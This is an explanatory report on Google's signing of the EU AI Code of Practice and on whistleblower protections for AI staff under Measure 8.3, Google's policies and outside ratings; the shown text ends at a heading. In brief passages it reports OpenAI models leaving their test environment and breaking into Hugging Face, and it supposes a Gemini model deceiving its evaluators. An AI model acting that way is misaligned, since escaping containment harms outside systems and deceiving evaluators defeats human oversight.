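# Google's signature of the EU AI Code of Practice and its protections for staff who raise concerns

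## What Google signed in 2025 and what the signature binds it to

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary and gives AI developers one way to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025, and Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories are to promote a "healthy risk culture". The listed signs of such a culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who take concerns to a public authority. How much Google owes its staff under this measure depends on the Code's legal status under the AI Act.

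### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act is a binding EU regulation. Part of it covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the rules, groups these extra duties under four heads:

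- evaluating the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the authorities;
- protecting the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

None of the four mentions employees. The staff measures fall under the duty to mitigate risk, because the glossary of the Code's safety chapter counts governance arrangements as a form of risk mitigation. Those arrangements include everything under Commitment 8, which contains Measure 8.3. The Code therefore treats the staff measures as one way to limit systemic risk, and the Act's general-purpose rules contain no separate labour right that matches them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also grades AI companies on safety, reproduces the full chapter as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

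Whether a company faces Article 55 depends largely on how much computation it used to train its model. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That is a hundred times the Commission's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. A company whose model exceeds the higher threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and their covering statement gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model that triggers them. They also warned that the fixed threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

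The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. According to the Commission, the process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the few with systemic-risk models. The title page of the Safety and Security chapter lists nine names, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

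### Google's decision to sign

Google announced in a blog post on 30 July 2025, three days before the Act's duties began to apply, that it would sign the Code. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* attributes the post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, to Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs. Walker hoped that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to good AI tools, and said Europe's economy could gain 8%, or €1.4 trillion, a year by 2034. He wrote that the final Code was better than the early drafts, but that Google still feared the Code and the Act would slow AI in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

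The post does not mention staff, whistleblowers, retaliation or reporting channels. Google neither welcomed Measure 8.3 nor objected to it. Walker's complaint about trade secrets comes closest, since an employee who reports a risk to a regulator may well hand over confidential material. But his stated concern was harm to model development and competitiveness, so it would be a stretch to read the complaint as a reservation about whistleblowing.

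Google signed the whole Code. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported on the morning of the announcement that Google would not opt out of any measure (*Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025). The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Google as a signatory without qualification. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had already refused the whole Code on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats.

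A signatory may withdraw at any time, but Google does not appear to have done so. When it joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, its head of EU affairs presented the step as building on the 2025 signature (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

### The legal weight of the signature

The Act binds Google whether or not it signs the Code. The Commission says, "The Code does not impose obligations." The Code describes a way to meet obligations that already exist, and a company that signs is choosing to show its compliance that way.

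Google could follow the Code and still be in breach of the Act. The first objective in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. However, the European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) contrast it with harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies draw up to go with EU laws. A company that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator starts by assuming it complies. The Code brings no such presumption, and it serves only until standards for general-purpose models exist.

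Measure 8.3 is not a statute, though the language used for it can suggest otherwise. Its text reads "Signatories will promote a healthy risk culture", and the Commission sometimes describes it in documents as something the Code "requires". Both wordings fairly describe what a company must do to claim that it follows the Code.

The European Commission tells prospective signatories that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and that they will benefit from greater trust. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code line by line. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission*, its 2025 summary of the guidelines, that adherence may count in a company's favour if a fine is being considered.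 The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

In exchange, a signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, within five business days of approving it. The Framework must describe who is responsible for which risks. Measure 10.1 also requires the signatory to keep track of its processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk, so that it can show the AI Office on request that it follows the chapter. On that basis the AI Office could reasonably ask Google how it promotes a healthy risk culture and what it tells staff about reporting. The public gets only a summarised Framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

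The Commission can back these requests with its powers under the Act, which apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), and call for corrective measures up to a recall from the market (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

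Suppose a signatory punished an engineer for writing to the AI Office about a dangerous model. The AI Office could treat this as a departure from Measure 8.3, ask for records and press the company to change its conduct. The company would find it harder to rely on the Code as proof that it manages risk properly, and might have to prove this by other means. But the AI Office could fine the company for the retaliation only if it breached the Act itself. The AI Office would have to argue that the company had failed in its Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a single act of retaliation seems like weak evidence of that. A pattern of silencing the people who run the risk assessments would be much stronger evidence. This is inference from the texts, since no published decision has tested it. The engineer would have to rely mainly on other sources of protection, especially the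 EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the Code expressly leaves unaffected.

### The timetable and enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to that older group, but the Gemini models Google has released since do not. The extra year probably matters little for Measure 8.3, because a risk culture applies across a company and Google can hardly maintain separate cultures for its old and new models.

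The EU amended the Act in the meantime through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes meant to simplify the rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its best-known change moved the duties for many "high-risk" systems, a separate category that covers uses of AI in sensitive areas, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The same law widened the AI Office's enforcement role. It did not postpone enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026 as planned, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The date for older models also seems unchanged, since the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, still give 2 August 2027.

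The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining its new powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. The Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, would not name the recipients. She confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and said the Commission had not written to everyone because it was already in close contact with some companies. Google did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

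The subjects Virkkunen listed were protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. She did not list the treatment of staff, though the letters themselves could still include a question about it. The AI Office has meanwhile opened its own whistleblower tool, so it may also hear from employees directly.

Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the chapter's drafters had called for an AI safety unit of 100. A unit this small may have to deal with stolen models and cyberattacks before workplace culture.

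By early December 2026 there was no sign that the AI Office had published a finding on Google's adherence to the Code, or on any company's adherence to Measure 8.3. The nearest thing is guidance in a study of how to interpret Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the Commission published on 28 October 2026. The study suggests priorities for putting Measure 8.3 into practice, but covers it in less depth than Measure 8.1, which deals with who inside a company answers for which risks. It describes Measure 8.1 as most in need of clarification and gives a detailed checklist only for that measure.

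## What Measure 8.3 says about retaliation and reporting channels

In Measure 8.3, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people who manage systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Whistleblowers, retaliation and reporting channels appear only in the list of examples that follows this duty.

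### The duty and the seven indicators

The drafters introduced the list as "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture. In paraphrase, the seven are:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's Safety and Security Framework clearly to staff.
2. People can speak clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk have enough independence to do so without bias, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
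4. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the Framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts properly on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps the policy readily available to them.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who take information about systemic risk to competent authorities, meaning public bodies with legal power to receive such reports and act on them.

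Because "and/or" links the last two items, a company can show a healthy culture through some of the indicators without the others, or through other evidence. Non-retaliation and yearly notice are signs that a company is keeping its promise to promote such a culture, but Google did not separately promise either of them.

The list in Measure 8.3 is not binding because the measure presents its items as "examples". The word "including" would have made them binding, since the chapter's glossary defines it as introducing a required minimum. Measure 8.2 uses it that way when it says the resources a company gives its risk managers "will include" staff, money, information and computing power.

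Retaliation can still count heavily against a signatory. A company that never surveys its staff only lacks one piece of favourable evidence, but dismissing someone for writing to the AI Office is evidence against the company, and it is hard to see how a well-explained Framework would outweigh that. Under recital (i) of the chapter, signatories must also interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company that satisfies a set checklist under Measure 8.1 is presumed to have complied, but Measure 8.3, which covers risk culture, has no such checklist and offers no equivalent presumption.

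### Who and what indicator 7 covers

Indicator 7 rules out direct or indirect retaliation "in any form", including termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. The milder examples matter because staff may fear other consequences more than dismissal. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, quotes an anonymous AI worker who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. A poor performance review given in retaliation would fall within indicator 7, though a worker might struggle to prove the motive.

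The indicator covers "any person" whose information comes from work-related activities for the signatory. This includes contractors and, on a natural reading, former staff. The indicator has no territorial limit.

The information must concern systemic risks from the company's own models. It does not have to reveal a breach of the law, and it can turn out to be wrong as long as the person had reasonable grounds to believe it. The wording does not require the person to have any particular motive.

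The limit on who may receive the information is much tighter. The glossary does not define "competent authorities". The AI Office clearly qualifies, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, probably does not, since it has no regulation to enforce. A report to a manager or an internal hotline falls outside indicator 7. Indicators 2, 4 and 5 favour such reports, but none of them mentions reprisals. This is odd, because most people try internal routes first. AIWI cites a 2021 report on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter internally.

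### Whether "publishing" covers the press

Indicator 7 protects "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, but "to competent authorities" comes eleven words after "information" and could apply to both verbs or only to "providing". If it applies to both, the indicator does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. If it applies only to "providing", then "publishing" has its ordinary meaning and the indicator also covers disclosures to the press.

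The wording slightly favours the reading that covers disclosures to the press. People don't ordinarily publish information to a regulator, so the narrow reading makes "publishing" almost redundant. The March 2025 draft had only "providing", so the drafters added "publishing" later, presumably for a reason.

The context favours the narrow reading. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public only under certain conditions, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public faces imminent danger. The wide reading of indicator 7 has no such conditions, and the last example on a list would be a strange place for the drafters to put so large a protection. The wide reading also fits poorly with recital (d), which preserves duties of confidentiality as far as EU law requires them. NEIWA (2025), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, noted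 that its members interpret even the Directive's own concept of public disclosure differently. Anyone deciding whether to call a journalist would be unwise to rely on the wide reading.

### What a company must do under indicator 6

Indicator 6 consists of a yearly notice and a policy that workers can readily find. The drafters mention a public website only as one way of making the policy available. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which cites the indicator in its material for grading companies on whistleblowing, also presents a website as an example. A page on the company intranet would do, provided that all workers can open it. A company without a public policy may therefore still meet indicator 6, though outsiders cannot check. The indicator also sets no standard for the policy's content, so a policy that never mentions systemic risk or the AI Office could satisfy it.

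Campaigners want AI companies to go further and publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI was due to launch a call for this on 30 July 2025, the day Google announced that it would sign the Code, backed by more than 30 organisations and experts. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) describes publication as a minimum standard. The group argues that outsiders need to be able to read about a whistleblowing system to judge it, and that these policies contain no trade secrets. It concedes that a published policy may still be bad.

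A public page would also let staff read the rules at home. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, some staff may hesitate even to look up the rules on a company system.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good legislation, treats remedies and notice to employees as separate elements of a whistleblower law. Measure 8.3 has no remedies.

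### How a commitment became an example

Earlier drafts of the Code gave more weight to staff protections. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, contained a whole commitment on whistleblowing. Signatories with more than 50 employees would have set up reporting channels and protections in line with the Directive. The draft also suggested ways to measure performance, such as keeping records of AI-related reports, sorted by type of concern, and of response times. Another measure would have required companies to keep evidence that they had a whistleblower policy and had told staff about it.

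The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, still had a separate commitment on non-retaliation, II.13. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities. They would also tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed. A separate measure listed five signs of a healthy risk culture, none of which concerned retaliation or yearly notice.

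| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of non-retaliation | Part of a commitment on whistleblowing | A commitment of its own | One of seven examples |
| Who is protected | People the Directive covers | Any worker | Any person with information from work for the company |
| What staff hear about | Reporting channels, and an AI Office mailbox if one exists | An AI Office mailbox, if one exists | The company's own policy |
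| Promoting a healthy risk culture | Encouraged | Required | Required |

The drafters explained the changes they made in March. They moved a summary of the Directive to a proposed recital because some stakeholders feared that including it in the Code would create legal ambiguity. They also derived what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk, because other stakeholders had pointed out that the Directive does not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees.

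They do not appear to have explained why that requirement then stopped being a commitment. The final wording protects more people and describes retaliation in more detail, but it has less force. The yearly notice also changed. Under the March text, Google would have had to tell its staff every year about the AI Office's reporting channel, which opened four months after the final Code came out, but the final text only requires it to tell them about its own policy.

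Consolidation may explain part of this change, since the number of safety commitments fell from sixteen to ten. Pressure from companies is possible but unproven. The industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* asked for less prescriptive measures but did not mention whistleblowing. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said model providers had won "important concessions" in the final Code. He did not list this change among them. AIWI did not mention it in its campaign announcement either.

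In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said that EU law does not adequately protect whistleblowers and urged the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. They wanted its users to have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets.

### What the law adds

Recital (d) preserves the Whistleblower Directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to people who report breaches of the Act. That protection began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

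The Directive gives workers several protections that the Code does not. Companies with at least 50 workers must run confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They must also explain how to report to outside authorities, which partly makes up for the lost mailbox notice. The Directive also protects people who report internally. If a whistleblower suffers harm and goes to court, the employer must prove that it acted for a reason other than the report.

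Indicator 7 is wider than the Directive in one respect. The Directive protects reports about breaches of certain EU laws, while indicator 7 also covers reports that a model is dangerous, even if its maker has broken no rule.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool opened on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*. It is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, such as employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, as the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. For the tool's first eight months, however, Article 87 did not yet protect people who used it to report a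 breach of the AI Act.

An incident in July 2026 showed why regulators might want such a channel. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The public has no comparable information about how companies treat their staff. A signatory need not compile the records it keeps under Measure 10.1 until the AI Office asks for them, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what it sends. Google could hold staff surveys, copies of yearly notices and figures on internal reports that no outsider has seen, so their absence from its website is weak evidence that they do not exist.

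### Three invented cases

Suppose an engineer at Google in Munich finds that managers left a test result out of a report to the AI Office. The result suggested that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She sends it to the AI Office in autumn 2026, and Google demotes her for doing so. The demotion meets every element of indicator 7, so it counts against Google under Measure 8.3. Her personal protection comes from the Directive and the German law that implements it. Hiding the result may well breach the Act, and the Directive treats a report to a relevant EU body like a report to a national authority. She did not have to go to her managers first. If this had happened a year earlier, Article 87 would not yet have helped her.

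A researcher at Google in London has the same result and gives it to a newspaper. His location does not exclude him from indicator 7, and if he had written to the AI Office, his position under the Code would be the same as the Munich engineer's. Because he went to the press, whether the indicator covers him depends on what "publishing" means. Google could argue that it covers only disclosure to authorities, and the AI Office might agree. Any legal claim he brought would rest mainly on UK law, which has its own conditions for disclosures to the media.

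The third person has left Google and publicly criticises one of its military contracts. Having left does not exclude her from protection, and a lawsuit against her could count as retaliation, since legal action is among the listed examples. But her criticism is about who the customer is and what the technology is for. Indicator 7 does not apply, even on the wide reading of "publishing", unless she also reveals something about a systemic risk from the model. The Directive is unlikely to help either, because objecting to a lawful contract is not reporting a breach. Her position would change if she told the AI Office that Google had removed safeguards from a model for the contract and that the same weakness affected the version on sale in Europe.

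## What Google's own documents and survey answers show

Google's public rules on raising concerns are part of its Code of Conduct, which applies to the whole company. Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models, described further internal rules in a survey for the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's regular grading of AI companies. Outsiders can rely only on Google's description of these internal rules.

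### The Google Code of Conduct

People at Google can raise concerns with a manager, a human resources representative, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or the Alphabet Helpline, a reporting line at Google's parent company. They can also mail concerns about the chief executive or other very senior managers to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, anonymously if they prefer. Google says staff can always report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. That would include writing to the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act.

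The helpline accepts anonymous reports from employees, temps, vendors, contractors and interns. Alphabet cannot contact people who withhold their names, so it asks them to check back in case it needs more information.

A single sentence prohibits retaliation against "any worker here at Google" who reports a possible violation of the Code of Conduct, company policies or the law, or who takes part in an investigation of one. It gives no examples of retaliation. But breaking the Code of Conduct can lead to dismissal, so a manager who retaliated would at least risk that penalty.

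This protection is wider than indicator 7 of Measure 8.3 in one way, because it covers people who report internally, but it is narrower in two others. The phrase "any worker here at Google" does not clearly include people who have left. The protection also applies to reports of violations, while indicator 7 protects information about systemic risk even if nobody has broken a rule. For example, a tester might find that a Gemini model can deceive its evaluators, when no law or company policy forbids the model's release. If the tester told the AI Office, indicator 7 would apply, but Google's public clause might not.

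The Code of Conduct never mentions AI. Google last updated it on 17 January 2024, about eighteen months before it signed the Code of Practice, so the text cannot be a response to Measure 8.3.

The document offers little protection to employees thinking of going to the press. Staff must not disclose confidential proprietary information in outside communications, and its confidentiality section has no exception for safety concerns. Google may look at messages on its own systems when it investigates suspected misconduct, so an employee who wants to stay anonymous would be wise to use a personal device.

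Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its published document on managing severe risks from its models, seems to add little for staff who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts safety frameworks among its possible sources on whistleblowing, but the only source it lists for Google's score is the company survey. The index does note that the framework states an aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That aim covers reports by Google itself and gives employees no route for reporting the same risk if managers decide not to.

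### The survey answers of late 2025

The Future of Life Institute surveys companies to fill gaps in what they publish. Its late 2025 survey had sixteen questions on whistleblowing, nearly all multiple choice. Google DeepMind's answers describe a much stronger system than the Code of Conduct does.

Future of Life Institute staff listed five kinds of concern that a policy might explicitly cover, and Google ticked them all:

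- violations of the law;
- violations of the company's public AI safety framework;
- credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, including loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system;
- pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress concerns;
- misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public.

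The third answer would close the gap in the tester's case. Google also said that its policy protects people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they turn out to be wrong. It said the protection also covers former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers with access to company systems and anyone who helps a whistleblower. Former employees and contractors have fewer reporting channels than current staff.

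Google chose the strongest survey option on investigations. Its whistleblowing function can open a case without management's approval, even one about senior managers, and can bring in outside experts. Google said the function also has its own AI experts. It claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the whistleblower may take the matter higher up or to a regulator. OpenAI and xAI said at the time that they had no specific timelines.

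Google's answer on anonymity was slightly weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google said it has technical measures to protect anonymous reporters, such as a hotline or an encrypted system. The other two companies chose an option that also promised confidentiality to people who give their names.

Google said that its policy explicitly prohibits all seven forms of retaliation listed in the survey: dismissal, demotion or bad reviews, pay cuts, exclusion from meetings or information, harassment, blacklisting within the industry, and legal action. These include all the examples in indicator 7. Google also said that it has defined penalties for retaliation and a documented procedure for investigating complaints about it. It did not tick the option for concrete remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement. In *building on workplace commitments* (2020), Google had committed to making arbitration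 optional in individual retaliation disputes, which would leave staff free to seek a remedy in court.

The defined penalties matter because investors had raised the issue years earlier. *Alphabet* (2021), a shareholder proposal on whistleblower protection from the investment firm Trillium, quoted a warning from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD argued that a ban on retaliation is unlikely to encourage reporting if the company has no system to enforce it, such as discipline for those who retaliate. Google's survey answer suggests that it now has such a system, though Google gave no example of a penalty.

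Two of Google's answers are hard to reconcile. Google claimed "full" protection for disclosures outside the company. The Future of Life Institute's question covered disclosures to regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, under conditions that included an imminent risk of serious harm and a failed internal report. But Google also said that its employment, separation or settlement agreements contain clauses that limit public disclosure, though they don't restrict internal reports or reports to regulators. Perhaps the clauses apply in ordinary circumstances and the policy overrides them in serious cases. An employee would need to see both the policy and the agreement to know, and a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The accuracy of the second answer depends on the wording of Google's contracts.

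The Institute sent out its next survey on 20 April 2026. Google replied that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the whistleblowing section, so its latest answers on whistleblowing are from late 2025. None of the sixteen questions covered whether Google tells staff about its policy every year or surveys them about raising concerns. The answers are therefore relevant mainly to indicator 7, and hardly at all to the yearly notice in indicator 6.

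### Whether Google has a public policy

The first question was whether the company had a whistleblowing policy covering its frontier AI staff, and whether people could read it without logging in. Google answered that it had a public policy. It linked to its Code of Conduct and added that it had "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". Yet the Future of Life Institute recorded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy, and did so again in the summer of 2026, so Google had apparently published no dedicated policy by then.

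The disagreement is about what counts as a policy. The Institute looks for a public document that sets out which concerns staff can report, whom the company protects, who oversees the process and how investigations work. The Code of Conduct lists reporting channels and bans retaliation, but it has no deadlines and no procedure for investigating a safety concern. Google fits the middle tier of the Institute's scale, which is for companies that have published only fragments of their policy.

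The Institute's argument is stronger. Loss-of-control scenarios, the 90-day deadline and the seven forms of retaliation are all missing from the Code of Conduct, so if they are written down anywhere, it must be in the internal policies. But the Institute was unfair to Google in noting that the company had not explained why it keeps its policy private, because only companies that said their policy was private were asked that question in the survey.

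Less depends on this for Measure 8.3, since indicator 6 does not require a public policy.

### Scores and grades

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It drew most of them from the EU's Whistleblower Directive and international guidelines, and added some specific to AI. Google averaged 4.9 in the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the highest of the eight companies. In the summer of 2026 it averaged 5.6, just behind Anthropic at 5.7 and ahead of OpenAI at 5.4.

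The rise probably does not reflect any improvement at Google, which had reported no changes. Several of its scores moved a long way all the same:

| Item | Google, winter 2025 | Google, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 8 |
| Protection for people who handle reports | 0 | 8 |
| Right to appeal against an investigation's outcome | 0 | 5 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 |
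| Feedback within three months | 2 | 2 |
| Policy easy to access | 2 | 2 |
| Overall average | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The simplest explanation is that the scorers judged the same answers differently the second time. Google also scored 0 and 2 for deadlines it had explicitly claimed to have, which is odd because it got full marks for other claims in the same survey. The scale is so unstable that differences of a few tenths between companies mean very little.

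Google's scores are also based on weaker evidence than those of its two closest rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute could read a published policy from each of those two companies. On protection for responsible disclosure to the media, Anthropic fell from 10 to 0 between the two editions and OpenAI from 10 to 5. Google kept its 10 based on a survey answer. It might have kept that score under a stricter reading of its internal policy, but nobody outside the company can check. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume they are truthful.

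The letter grades come from a separate process. Seven outside experts received evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, decided for themselves how to weigh it, and graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The Institute then averaged their grades. Google DeepMind got a C overall, third of nine companies, and a C- for governance and accountability. Anthropic got a B in that area and OpenAI got a C.

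The panel credited companies that had disclosed policy details with offering several reporting channels, covering AI-specific concerns and providing some protection against retaliation. It found them much weaker in how they investigate reports and check that the system works. It also judged that Google DeepMind's record did not match its policy, citing "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts".

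The C- is a poor measure of whether Google follows Measure 8.3. The grade also covers the company's legal structure, and dissent over a military contract need not involve a systemic risk or a report to an authority. The panel saw the indicator on yearly notice in its background material, but the Institute told members not to treat that material as a grading rubric. The Index's separate item on the Code of Practice records only that Google signed.

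According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel's main recommendations to Google DeepMind included clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit, but did not mention whistleblowing. The Institute said it was unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives. This also matters to whistleblowers, because an internal report about a dangerous model achieves little if the person who receives it cannot stop the release.

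### The policies OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, last updated in January 2026, explains what staff can report, how the company investigates and how it protects them. It specifically protects disclosures to any national, federal, state or local agency that enforces the law. By spring 2026 OpenAI was also promising to acknowledge reports within seven days and give updates within 30, and the Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for both deadlines.

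Anthropic's public policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, and explains how staff can report breaches and how the company investigates them. Anthropic released the policy internally in February 2026 and later posted it online. A broader policy, on violations of the law and company rules, remains internal.

If Google's survey answers are accurate, its rules match or beat these policies on several points. For example, Google claims a 90-day limit for reaching an outcome, which goes further than OpenAI has promised. But if an OpenAI employee's report goes unanswered for a month, the employee, a journalist or a regulator can point to a public promise. A Google employee in the same position could cite only an internal document, and might hesitate to show it to anyone outside the company.

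### The case for publishing

AIWI, the non-profit campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, puts Google DeepMind at Level 0, the lowest of its three transparency levels. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy, bans retaliation in general terms and gives contact details. At Level 1, it publishes the full policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and what staff think of the process.

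AIWI's main argument is that staff need to know their protections before they have something to report. A large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed at leading AI companies did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One person who answered its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A well-drafted internal policy is therefore weak evidence that people would use it. AIWI gives no percentages or breakdown by company, so its results cannot show whether Google DeepMind's staff are among the uninformed.

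AIWI also points out that publication is common elsewhere. The chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken publish their policies, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. OpenAI published its policy only after revelations about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, and AIWI wants other companies to publish theirs before they have a scandal. In an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, Google's whistleblowing system ranked among the bottom three. That result contrasts with Google's high marks from the Future of Life Institute, though the Dutch comparison was not specific to AI. AIWI also supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the two organisations' findings are not fully independent.

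Neither organisation identifies a published staff survey, count of whistleblowing reports or outside audit of the system at Google. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 for measuring effectiveness, for training and for independent certification. A zero can mean that the institute had no information, and most other companies got the same marks. Google says in its Code of Conduct that it is open about how often complaints of misconduct and retaliation arise, so it may well share such figures with staff.

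Even if Google published a count of internal reports, a low number could mean either that little goes wrong or that people keep quiet. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, which found that more reports went with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A staff survey, like the one described in indicator 4 of Measure 8.3, would help to distinguish between these two explanations. The Future of Life Institute sets its threshold for good practice at 70% of staff agreeing, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

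## What the treatment of staff shows

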